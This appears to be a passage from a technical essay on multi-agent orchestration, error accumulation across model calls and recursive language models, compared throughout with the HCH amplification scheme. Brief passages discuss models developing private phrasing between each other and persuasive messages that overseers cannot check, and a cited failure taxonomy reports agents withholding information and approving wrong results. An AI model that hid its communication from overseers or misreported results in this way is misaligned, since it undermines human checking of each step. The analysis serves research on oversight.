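AOrchestra trained a small orchestrator to imitate a stronger one. Before training, the system solved 57% of GAIA tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as orchestrator and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash doing the subtasks. Ruan and colleagues then recorded 2,000 runs with Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator and trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce its decisions. Accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 80% when Gemini 3 Flash orchestrated. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than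 better task decomposition. This method resembles the step in iterated amplification where a model learns to copy an overseer, except that the overseer here is another model.

The other method is to reward results. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the models under it unchanged. In each round, the orchestrator proposes an intermediate goal, plans subtasks and their dependencies, assigns the subtasks, and uses the combined results to choose the next goal.

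Such training faces Wentworth's problem of credit assignment, because it has to work out which of many decisions made a run succeed or fail. Liu and colleagues go back to a decision, keep everything that came before it, make the choice again and rerun the rest of the task. Suppose that *n* continuations follow from a certain plan and *k* of them end in a correct answer. The plan's reward for performance is

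R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. R is the estimated probability that the plan has a higher true success rate than a plan that failed all *n* times. A plan that never succeeds gets 0.5. One success in one run gives 0.83, while four in four gives 0.996, so the reward takes account of how much evidence there is. Further rewards favour plans that cost less than the alternatives tried at the same point, and plans that are complete enough for the program to run.

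Across seven tests, the trained orchestrator beat its strongest rivals by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The method depends on tasks that are easy to rerun and have known answers. A company cannot repeat last year with a different plan to find out which manager's decision mattered, which may be why Wentworth thought credit assignment was so hard.

This is the kind of end-to-end training that Habryka expected in 2023, applied to splitting tasks. The rewards don't depend on whether a person could follow the briefs or whether the briefs leave out something the user cares about. But the models that receive the briefs were not trained alongside the orchestrator, so the private phrasing that worried Christiano is less likely to develop.

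### Splitting and merging

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well models do the orchestrator's job. It has eight tasks with 50 examples each. In one, the system must download the right versions of about eleven files from a collection full of drafts and duplicates. Others include finding the cause of a software failure, filling in a table from web searches, and writing a survey article from several papers. The orchestrator may not use tools or answer by itself, and part of the material is hidden from it, so it has to rely on subagents. All orchestrators choose their subagents from the same pool of models.

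Of the ten orchestrators, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score (50.5), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43.5). Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 but did comparatively well on tasks that depend on assigning work to the right subagent. It also ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Running many subagents saves little time if they wait for one another or repeat the same work.

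Gao and colleagues then had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split the task, created and briefed subagents, and combined their results. Scores for combining were consistently the lowest, and weaker models' scores fell most there. The largest drops came on the survey articles and the web tables, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial results into one.

A likely reason is that splitting requires understanding the question, whereas merging also requires deciding which answers to believe. An orchestrator that has never seen the annual reports has only the answer "none" for company 45. SwarmBench's rules make this decision harder than it is in many products. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent can open the report and check. A model also assigns the grades, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias. The finding is still consistent with OpenAI's 2021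 work on summarizing books, in which summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps.

Some of the weakness seems to come from missing knowledge. Gao and colleagues had a model extract lessons from earlier runs and added them to the orchestrator's prompt. GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles and from 10.0 to 16.4 on diagnosing failures. The earlier runs came from the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tasks. The most useful lessons on average were profiles of what each subagent model was good and bad at, which Hugh doesn't need in HCH because he consults only copies of himself.

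### Why HCH keeps messages narrow

Product designers shorten handoffs to save tokens and limit context rot. When a longer message gives better results, they lengthen it, and a fork passes on everything. Weak HCH keeps messages short so that a person can judge each one without seeing the whole. Short messages also leave less room for the elaborate persuasion that Wentworth and Hubinger feared. Yan instead advises sharing full traces, which may well produce better software, but a person who wanted to check a single step would have to read the whole record behind it.

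If models could handle long contexts without losing accuracy, product designers would have less reason to keep handoffs short, but the reason for keeping them short in HCH would remain. The two designs look alike now partly because models and people both have trouble with very long texts.

Short messages are also safer in HCH than in an agent, because copies of Hugh will tend to guess correctly what he meant by an undefined term. Subagents running the same model may guess alike, as Anthropic's did when they all favoured content farms, but they do so because they share the model's habits. The analyst's intention reaches them only through two handoffs, first to the lead agent and then into the brief.

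## How errors accumulate across many model calls

Subagent 45 mistakenly answered "none", which gave the lead agent no reason to ask again, so the error went into the table. In a system with hundreds of calls, this can happen at any of them. Whether the final answer is right depends on the number of calls, how reliable each one is, and how many mistakes get caught.

### A tree of 121 calls

Suppose that every call is right with probability p, that one call's success has no bearing on another's, and that the final answer is right only if all n calls are right. Then the chance of a right answer is

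P = p^n

A tree in which each call splits its problem into three, down to four levels below the first call, contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. If each call is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right with probability 0.99^121, or about 30%. A chain of 121 calls has the same probability, because only the number of calls matters here. Many scaffolds use one call to split a problem and another to merge the answers. Counting those separately gives 161 calls and a probability of about 20%.

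Splitting a problem can still help, because small questions are easier than large ones. This tree succeeds 30% of the time, so splitting helps here only if a single call attempting the whole problem would succeed less often than that.

One remedy is to put each question to three calls and take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so it is right with probability

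v = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 99%, a majority vote of three is right about v = 99.97% of the time, and the whole tree succeeds about 96% of the time, using three times as many model calls. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the three voters err independently. Suppose instead that half of each voter's errors are shared, so that all three make the same mistake on 0.5% of questions, and the rest are independent. The vote then fails on about 0.51% of questions, and the tree succeeds 54% of the time. Adding voters barely helps, because it removes only the independent errors.

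| Who answers each question | Errors per question | Chance that the whole tree is right |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 1% | 30% |
| Three calls with independent errors | 0.03% | 96% |
| Three calls that share half their errors | 0.51% | 54% |
| Any number of calls that share half their errors | At least 0.5% | At most 55% |

### Where the assumptions fail

Many tasks tolerate some errors. In the HCH tree for the annual reports, 3,311 people who were each right 99% of the time would almost never produce a perfect table. But the entry for one company depends mainly on the copy in charge of its report and ten readers, so it has about a 90% chance (0.99^11) of being right. On average, about 269 of the 300 entries would be right, but the analyst couldn't tell from the table which 31 were wrong.

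A parent call may also catch a child's mistake. Suppose each parent in the 121-call tree detects 90% of its children's errors, never rejects a right answer, and repeats the call once when it finds an error. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the tree's chance of success rises from 30% to 87%. If parents detect half of the errors, the chance is 54%. Voting among three calls with shared errors gives the same result, but it adds two calls for every question, while this checking adds about one call per two hundred. The first call has no parent, so its mistakes remain unless a person checks its answer.

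Repairing an error takes few tokens only if the program knows which call failed. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a failure in the third of five subtasks in diagnosing a server fault. A version that used a single prompt had to start again, which took 904 tokens. A fixed sequence of five calls reran the failed call and the two after it, using 1,632 tokens. A version that checked each output before passing it on reran only the failed call, using 436 tokens, but it used 2,716 tokens in an ordinary run, compared with 904 for the single prompt. It would need about four failures per run to use fewer tokens overall than the single prompt, and at most 2% of subtasks failed the check when no failure was simulated. All three versions found the right cause in all ten runs.

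The simulated failure was a missing field, which an ordinary program can detect. A check for missing fields would not catch a wrong answer in the right format, such as "none" for company 45.

Some errors come from how a problem is split. Of the 121 calls in the tree, 40 divide a problem. If each had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly, and nothing else failed, the final answer would be right only 67% of the time. Voting among the children can't fix a bad split, because they would all be working on the wrong question. For example, if the brief doesn't say what counts as a lawsuit over AI, all three subagents reading the report for company 45 will lack that definition. Voting on the splits is possible, but two good splits of the same problem may look quite different, which makes it hard to identify a majority.

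### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula p^n also assumes that the hundredth call is as reliable as the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began from the same assumption and worked out how many steps a model could complete. If it is to succeed with probability s, the number is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

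Sinha and colleagues then tested whether reliability stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken more than four times as many turns.

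Part of the decline came from the lengthening context. To test whether earlier mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect when every past answer was right, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers called this effect *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text consistently, so mistakes in the context make further mistakes more probable. Larger models coped better with long contexts but were still prone to self-conditioning.

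Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every past answer was wrong. These models did not refer to their old answers in their reasoning, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the old turns also helped models that did not reason first, which is an argument for the fresh context that HCH gives each copy of Hugh. A call that receives only the current total can't imitate the errors that led to it, but it also has even less chance of detecting that the total is wrong.

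Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors at different steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 9,800 steps. Taking a majority vote among several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

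These results come from a task with one right answer per step and no chance to go back. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA, but their measure of success did not count a model's corrections of its own errors.

### A million moves of a puzzle

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under good conditions, voting can keep errors out of a task with more than a million steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the success rate of leading models fell to zero after five or six disks.

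The system, called MAKER, makes each move as follows:

1. The program starts several calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. Each call returns one move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
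5. The winning position goes to the next group of calls.

If the right answer has only one rival, the chance that it wins by a margin of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

MAKER, which uses voting at each step, completed a million-step puzzle without an error. For answers of ordinary length, the models got about one step in a thousand wrong. At that rate, the chance of a million correct steps without voting is effectively zero. If an answer is accepted only once it leads by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%, and with a lead of three votes it rises to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

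The voting depends on making the subtasks tiny. If each call made many moves, few calls would get every move right, and the program would need many more calls before enough answers agreed. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, calls making 100 moves each would cost about 2.7 times as much per move as calls making one. Calls making 1,000 moves each would cost about 23,000 times as much per move.

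Errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. The actual number was much higher when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Very long answers were also wrong about 10% of the time, typically because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because calls with muddled reasoning were more likely to fail on the same step.

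Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the published wrong answers, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. Both answers moved disk 13 onto that stack, but one wrote it at the beginning of the list and the other at the end. The program counted these as different answers, so it did not combine their votes. Under a voting rule that recognised answers with the same meaning, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest for more open tasks, the correct answer would have to beat the combined votes for both.

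The main objection to MAKER as evidence about HCH is that people supplied the decomposition. The prompt instructed every call to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk, which left little room for judgement. The position of the disks also contains everything the next call needs, so a short handoff loses nothing. An analyst working out what counts as a lawsuit over AI has no such complete summary to pass on. Meyerson and colleagues agree that they tested the execution of a known strategy and left finding a strategy to later work.

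In a smaller, preliminary experiment, calls to the same model proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, other calls voted on the proposals, and the program repeated this down to a fixed depth. Further calls then voted on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a recursive tree in which the model chooses the splits, but there are well-known ways to split a multiplication.

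### Where multi-agent runs fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied less orderly tasks. They examined records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure, known as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of three broader groups, based on more than 200 records:

| Group | Share | What it corresponds to in a call tree |
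|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | Poor splits, unclear briefs or roles, and agents that ignore them |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Handoffs that omit something, or that the receiver ignores |
| Task verification | 21.30% | Missing or faulty checks on the result |

A larger collection has since extended this to 1,642 records, with a language model doing the labelling, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

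Few of these failures look like independent errors that each call makes one time in a hundred. Most involve what one agent tells another or how results are checked. However, the first group also includes agents that disobey a clear instruction, which is as much the model's error as the designer's, so design errors and model errors are hard to separate. The shares are fractions of the failures that occurred, so they don't measure how often a well-built system fails.

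*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories for agents that carry out investigations. It reports rates of 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification, 0.8% for withholding relevant information, and 9.1% for approving a wrong result. Failures of this last kind strongly predicted failure of the whole task. That fits the arithmetic for parent calls that check results, since a mistake matters most when the call that should catch it accepts it. A later taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that keep private information and work for different people. It includes a category for agents that delegate work without integrating the results, and finds the same fault in the systems that MAST covers.

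Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their reason, which is that even an organisation of sophisticated people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. Wentworth made a similar argument about HCH. The runs in MAST predate the models of 2026, though, and a better model can write a clearer brief. It can also ask a question that an older one would have skipped, but only if the scaffold lets it ask questions.

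### The half-life of an agent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the time people need. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This is human working time, so the agent may finish much sooner.

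Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t would then be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is p^n again, with minutes in place of calls. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

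The rule predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Later models deviated further from the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18.

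A low ratio means that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than the half-life rule predicts. Ord also noticed this pattern in the human results. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. By 2026, with more data, Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates also decline as a task goes on.

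*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't support that conclusion. For example, half of all tasks could have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half a half-life of two hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. Then 29% of runs would fail in the first 15 minutes' worth of work, but only 9% of those that survived two hours' worth would fail in the next 15 minutes. The average failure rate would fall because nearly all the surviving runs were on easier tasks, not because any agent became more reliable partway through a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

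Running the same task several times can help show whether the failure rate is constant within a task. If it is, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If the rate rises as a task goes on, the two short runs do better, because they avoid the second half-hour, when failure is more likely. A constant rate also implies that the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

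That suggests that failure rates rise within a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's first data release also suggest this, if several assumptions hold that the data can't confirm. In the second release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also occur because human time is a poor guide to what agents find difficult. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the length of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

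According to Zhao, other researchers found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous (all successes or all failures), compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Some tasks are too hard for a given agent, so three copies of it will fail together. Voting on such a task can make the result worse if the copies agree on a wrong answer.

### Longer horizons and recovery from errors

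Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes in March 2025. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its set and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

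If the half-life rule is roughly right, agents improved 12-fold that year, from one fatal error per 85 minutes of human work to one per 17 hours. They may make far fewer mistakes, or they may make as many as before and repair 11 out of every 12. A time horizon can't distinguish between these explanations because it reflects only mistakes that spoil the final result. Agents probably both make fewer mistakes and repair more of them. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models were both more accurate and less affected by earlier errors, and an agent writing software can find mistakes by running its program.

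Many tasks have no test that would show an agent it needs to go back and fix an error. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, for example, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons measured on tasks with checkable answers therefore probably overstate how well agents recover from errors in this kind of work.

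The exact horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Few tasks are that long, and the human times for some are only guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

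Even an agent with a 12-hour horizon would often fail on a large tree of tasks. Under the half-life rule, it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. A tree of 121 such tasks would have a 30% chance of complete success, unless parent calls caught some of the errors.

### What reliable nodes require

For the 3,311 people in the HCH example to have a 90% chance of making no mistakes, each could err only about once in 31,000 questions, and no one reads 20 pages of an annual report that reliably. MAKER's voting rule could reduce these errors. If each question went to enough people for one answer to lead by three votes, people who were each right 99% of the time would have a 99.7% chance of getting every question right as a group.

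HCH can't use voting directly, because the voters would all be Hugh. Asking Hugh's machine the same question three times produces the same answer each time, including any errors. Voting works slightly better for language models because their answers vary between runs, but runs of one model also share habits and gaps in knowledge. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike. Hugh could do something similar by reaching the same fact by different routes. One copy might read the report for company 45 and list its lawsuits, while another searches court records for the company's name. If they disagree, the copy above them has a reason to investigate.

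Checking an answer by a second route is most useful near the top of the tree, where a wrong split affects everything below. It also offers some protection against a persuasive false message, as long as the two routes don't both rely on the message's author. But if two copies of Hugh both misunderstand what the analyst meant by "a lawsuit over AI", they will agree however they search, and only the analyst can point out the mistake.

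## Models that call themselves (2023–2026)

In HCH, every copy of Hugh can consult further copies about parts of his question. Until about mid-2026, Claude Code and Codex by default allowed only one layer of subagents, which had to do the work themselves. In a smaller line of research, a model can call itself on part of its problem, and the new call can split that part again.

### Early designs

In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained language models to do long arithmetic by calling themselves. To add 408 and 351, the model writes a sub-question such as 8 + 1 and puts a special marker where the answer should go. The marker makes the program open a new context containing only the sub-question. A fresh run of the model answers it, splitting it further if necessary, and the answer replaces the marker in the original context.

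A version of GPT-3 trained like this, with a context window of 2,048 tokens, was almost perfect at 48-digit addition and 16-digit multiplication, where the full working can take tens of thousands of tokens. But the training examples showed the model how to split each problem, using the methods children learn at school. Lee and Kim could not get the same behaviour accurately enough by prompting alone, because one problem may contain thousands of sub-problems and each must be solved correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Training on 8-digit multiplication also did not prepare a model for 16-digit multiplication.

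Later systems left the splitting to a prompted model. ADaPT (2024), short for "as-needed decomposition and planning", has a model attempt each step and splits it only if the attempt fails, much as a sensible Hugh would. This uses fewer model calls, but it depends on detecting failures, and a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed. THREAD (2025) lets a model start child threads while it writes, and ReDel (2024) is a toolkit for building agents that start further agents. Neither can take an input longer than the model's context window, such as 300 annual reports.

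### The prompt as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, got around this limit by keeping the user's prompt out of the context window. From the outside, a *recursive language model* (RLM) behaves like an ordinary model that takes in text and returns text. Inside, a scaffold starts a Python session, stores the prompt there as a variable, and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to read parts of it. In outline:

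```
function RLM(prompt):
    start a Python session that holds prompt as a variable
    history = length of prompt, its first words, how to read parts of it
    repeat:
        code = Model(history)
        run code in the session    # code may call a model on parts of prompt
        history = history + code + the start of whatever it printed
    until code has set the variable "final"
    return final
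```

The model can split the prompt, search it or send pieces of it elsewhere without reading it. The answer is also stored in a variable, so it can be longer than what the model could write in one context. The code makes the sub-calls, so a two-line loop can start thousands of them, whereas an orchestrator that starts subagents one by one has to write out each brief.

### The annual reports in a Python session

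Suppose the analyst's prompt contains all 300 reports, about 30 million tokens. A run might go like this:

1. The first call learns that the prompt is a list of 300 texts, and prints the opening page of one.
2. It writes a loop that sends each report to a separate model call with the same question, and stores the replies in a variable named `answers`.
3. The loop runs. As with the subagents, call 12 finds the $4 million settlement and call 45 wrongly returns "none".
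4. The first call prints a few of the answers to check their format.
5. It writes code that adds up the costs and puts the finished table in `final`.

Ordinary code does the adding, so the model doesn't have to do any arithmetic. Combining results was the weakest skill of the orchestrators that Gao and colleagues tested. An RLM avoids that problem whenever a program can combine the results, but a program can't merge several papers into a survey article. All 300 calls also get the same brief, so the question is equally precise for every report, but any gap in it affects every call.

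The first call may receive fewer than half of the 300 answers in a single turn. A version of the scaffold described in Prime Intellect's *Recursive Language Models* (2026) shows the main model at most 8,192 characters of printed output per turn by default, or about 136 answers at 60 characters each. The rest remain in the variable, where code can count or search them, but the model has to choose what to search for.

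Reading everything would cost about $7.50 at the GPT-5-mini price that Zhang and colleagues give. A cheaper program would first search the reports for "artificial intelligence" and send only the matches to a model. Models often filter this way in real runs. In one run, which cost eight cents, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents and had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. It searched for likely words, found the right article, sent it to a sub-call, and confirmed the name with two more sub-calls.

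The same method would miss a company whose report says "automated candidate screening" and never mentions AI. No model would have read that report, so no model could have misjudged it or flagged it as doubtful. In the tests with 1,000 documents, a run cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read every document once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The average run must therefore have left a good part of them unread.

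### Results at depths zero to three

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the first call and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls, so the model was calling a relative rather than itself. They gave it four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions about a collection of computer code
- 150 questions that each require facts from several of 1,000 documents
- 50 questions about the make-up of a long unlabelled list, such as whether more of its entries ask for a number or for a definition
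- 20 requests for every pair of users in such a list who meet some condition

Scores are percentages. Depth is the maximum number of levels of calls that the scaffold allowed below the first.

| Method | Code | Documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
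| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they do not fit in its 272,000-token context window. Moving the prompt out of the window accounts for nearly all the improvement on the documents and the code. On both, an RLM without sub-calls did almost as well as one with them, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the RLM at depth 1 once it had the prompt in a file.

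Sub-calls helped on the list, where nearly every line requires judgment. Without them, the model could only write code that searched for keywords. On the pairs, scores kept rising as depth increased to 3, which is the best evidence in the paper for real recursion, although it comes from only 20 tasks. Sub-calls don't explain all of the RLM's advantage on the pairs, since it beat OpenCode by a wide margin even without them. One likely reason is the length of the answers. In one run, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs, and code can list these instantly and return them as a variable.

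Costs varied widely. At depth 1, a run on the list cost $0.43 on average, about three times as much as GPT-5 alone, while a run on the code questions cost slightly less than GPT-5 alone. The typical run was cheap, but a few very long ones raised the average.

The pattern changed with Qwen3-Coder, an open model that makes more programming mistakes. Its accuracy on the code questions fell from 66% without sub-calls to 44% at depth 3, and its score on the list also fell beyond depth 1. Its accuracy on the documents rose from 46% to 69%. Beyond depth 1, every sub-call above the lowest level has to run its own Python session, so a model that often writes faulty code has more chances to fail.

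### Runs that went wrong

Qwen3-Coder also had trouble stopping. On one of the pairs tasks, it had a complete answer in a variable after its first turn. It then checked the answer, started over, repeated the whole process five times, and finally gave a different, wrong answer. Until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt, it sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls on simple tasks where GPT-5 made about ten. Some models returned their plan as the final answer.

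*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats some of these tests with other models, reports similar trouble. One level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on the list task from 0% to 42.1%, but two levels led to endless sub-calls and badly formatted answers. On the simple task of finding one fact in a long text, recursion lowered the same model's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to six questions, but the delay is too large to be chance.

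Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, fixed the recursion depth at one and compared each model with and without the scaffold on 50 questions per task. With GPT-5-mini, the scaffold helped on long inputs, hurt on mathematics and made every task slower. On questions that required web research, it helped only when the prompt included advice to divide the question and send the parts to sub-calls. The same advice hurt GLM 4.6. The scaffold alone almost doubled that model's score, but with the advice the model nearly stopped making sub-calls and scored just over half of what it did with no scaffold.

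Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on advice when they used an RLM for long chains of reasoning instead of long inputs. On a test of problems with many linked parts, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% and the RLM solved 50.6%. The RLM did better than GPT-5.2 alone on chess problems (93% against 36.6%) but worse on mathematics (5.6% against 26%). The researchers then gave the RLM detailed instructions to list the parts and their dependencies, send out every part whose inputs were ready, and check each answer before any other part used it, for instance by asking again in different words. With these instructions, the RLM solved 65.6% overall and 32% of the mathematics problems. Similar instructions without the scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6%.

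That procedure is close to what a careful Hugh might do. But people wrote it for this type of problem, whereas in HCH, Hugh has to think of it himself.

### Subagents under another name

Given these results, one could object that an RLM is just an orchestrator with subagents. At depth 1, the call tree has exactly that shape, and the sub-calls can do less than Claude Code's subagents, since each is a single model call without tools. The word "recursive" fits only from depth 2, where sub-calls can make their own sub-calls.

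Zhang and colleagues reply that other systems put the user's prompt in the context window and have the model write out each sub-task. In one comparison, they let a coding agent make sub-calls from its code but left the prompt in its window. The agent scored 0% on the documents and 40% on the list, compared with 91.3% and 56% for the RLM. The stored prompt is therefore a real difference, but it concerns how information reaches the calls, and we can learn little about recursion from it.

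*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) supports this reading. It describes an alternative scaffold that makes no sub-calls and uses signs of the model's uncertainty to revise its programs. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, this scaffold could match the gains from recursion, and most of the improvement over the plain model came from handling the input through code. However, these tests used tasks that need little depth, and a proof or a game may need much more.

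### What unlimited depth can compute

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied what recursion could achieve in principle. Their *recursive model* has two operations, call and return. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a sub-question. A return closes that context, discards its reasoning and adds the answer to the context that made the call. Paused contexts stay in storage, so the model never has to read more than one context at a time.

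They measure *local context*, the length of the longest single context, separately from the total. Let n be the length of the problem and S(n) a bound on local context that is at least n. Their main theorem, published in March 2026, is

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most exp(O(S(n))) steps, where O(S(n)) means some fixed multiple of S(n). The right side is the class of problems that recursive models can solve with local context O(S(n)) and no limit on depth or total tokens. So a modest context is enough for an exponentially long computation.

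One of their proofs splits the computation into questions about single steps, much as Hubinger's proof for weak HCH does. Even with a trillion steps, each step's number needs only about 40 binary digits, so each context stays short.

If local context may grow only polynomially with the length of the problem, the different arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
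| One text that keeps growing | Those solvable in polynomial time |
| One text with perfect summaries | PSPACE |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | At least PSPACE, and no more if the models and tools need only polynomial memory |
| Recursion to any depth | All those solvable in exponential time |

The last row is the class that Hubinger showed weak HCH can reach. Yang and colleagues also prove that no way of managing a single text can beat summarising, and that a more elaborate scaffold can't beat plain calls and returns if each of its calls has the same limited memory. The advantage of deep recursion over summarising depends on exponential time being more powerful than polynomial memory. Most researchers believe it is, but the theorem does not prove it.

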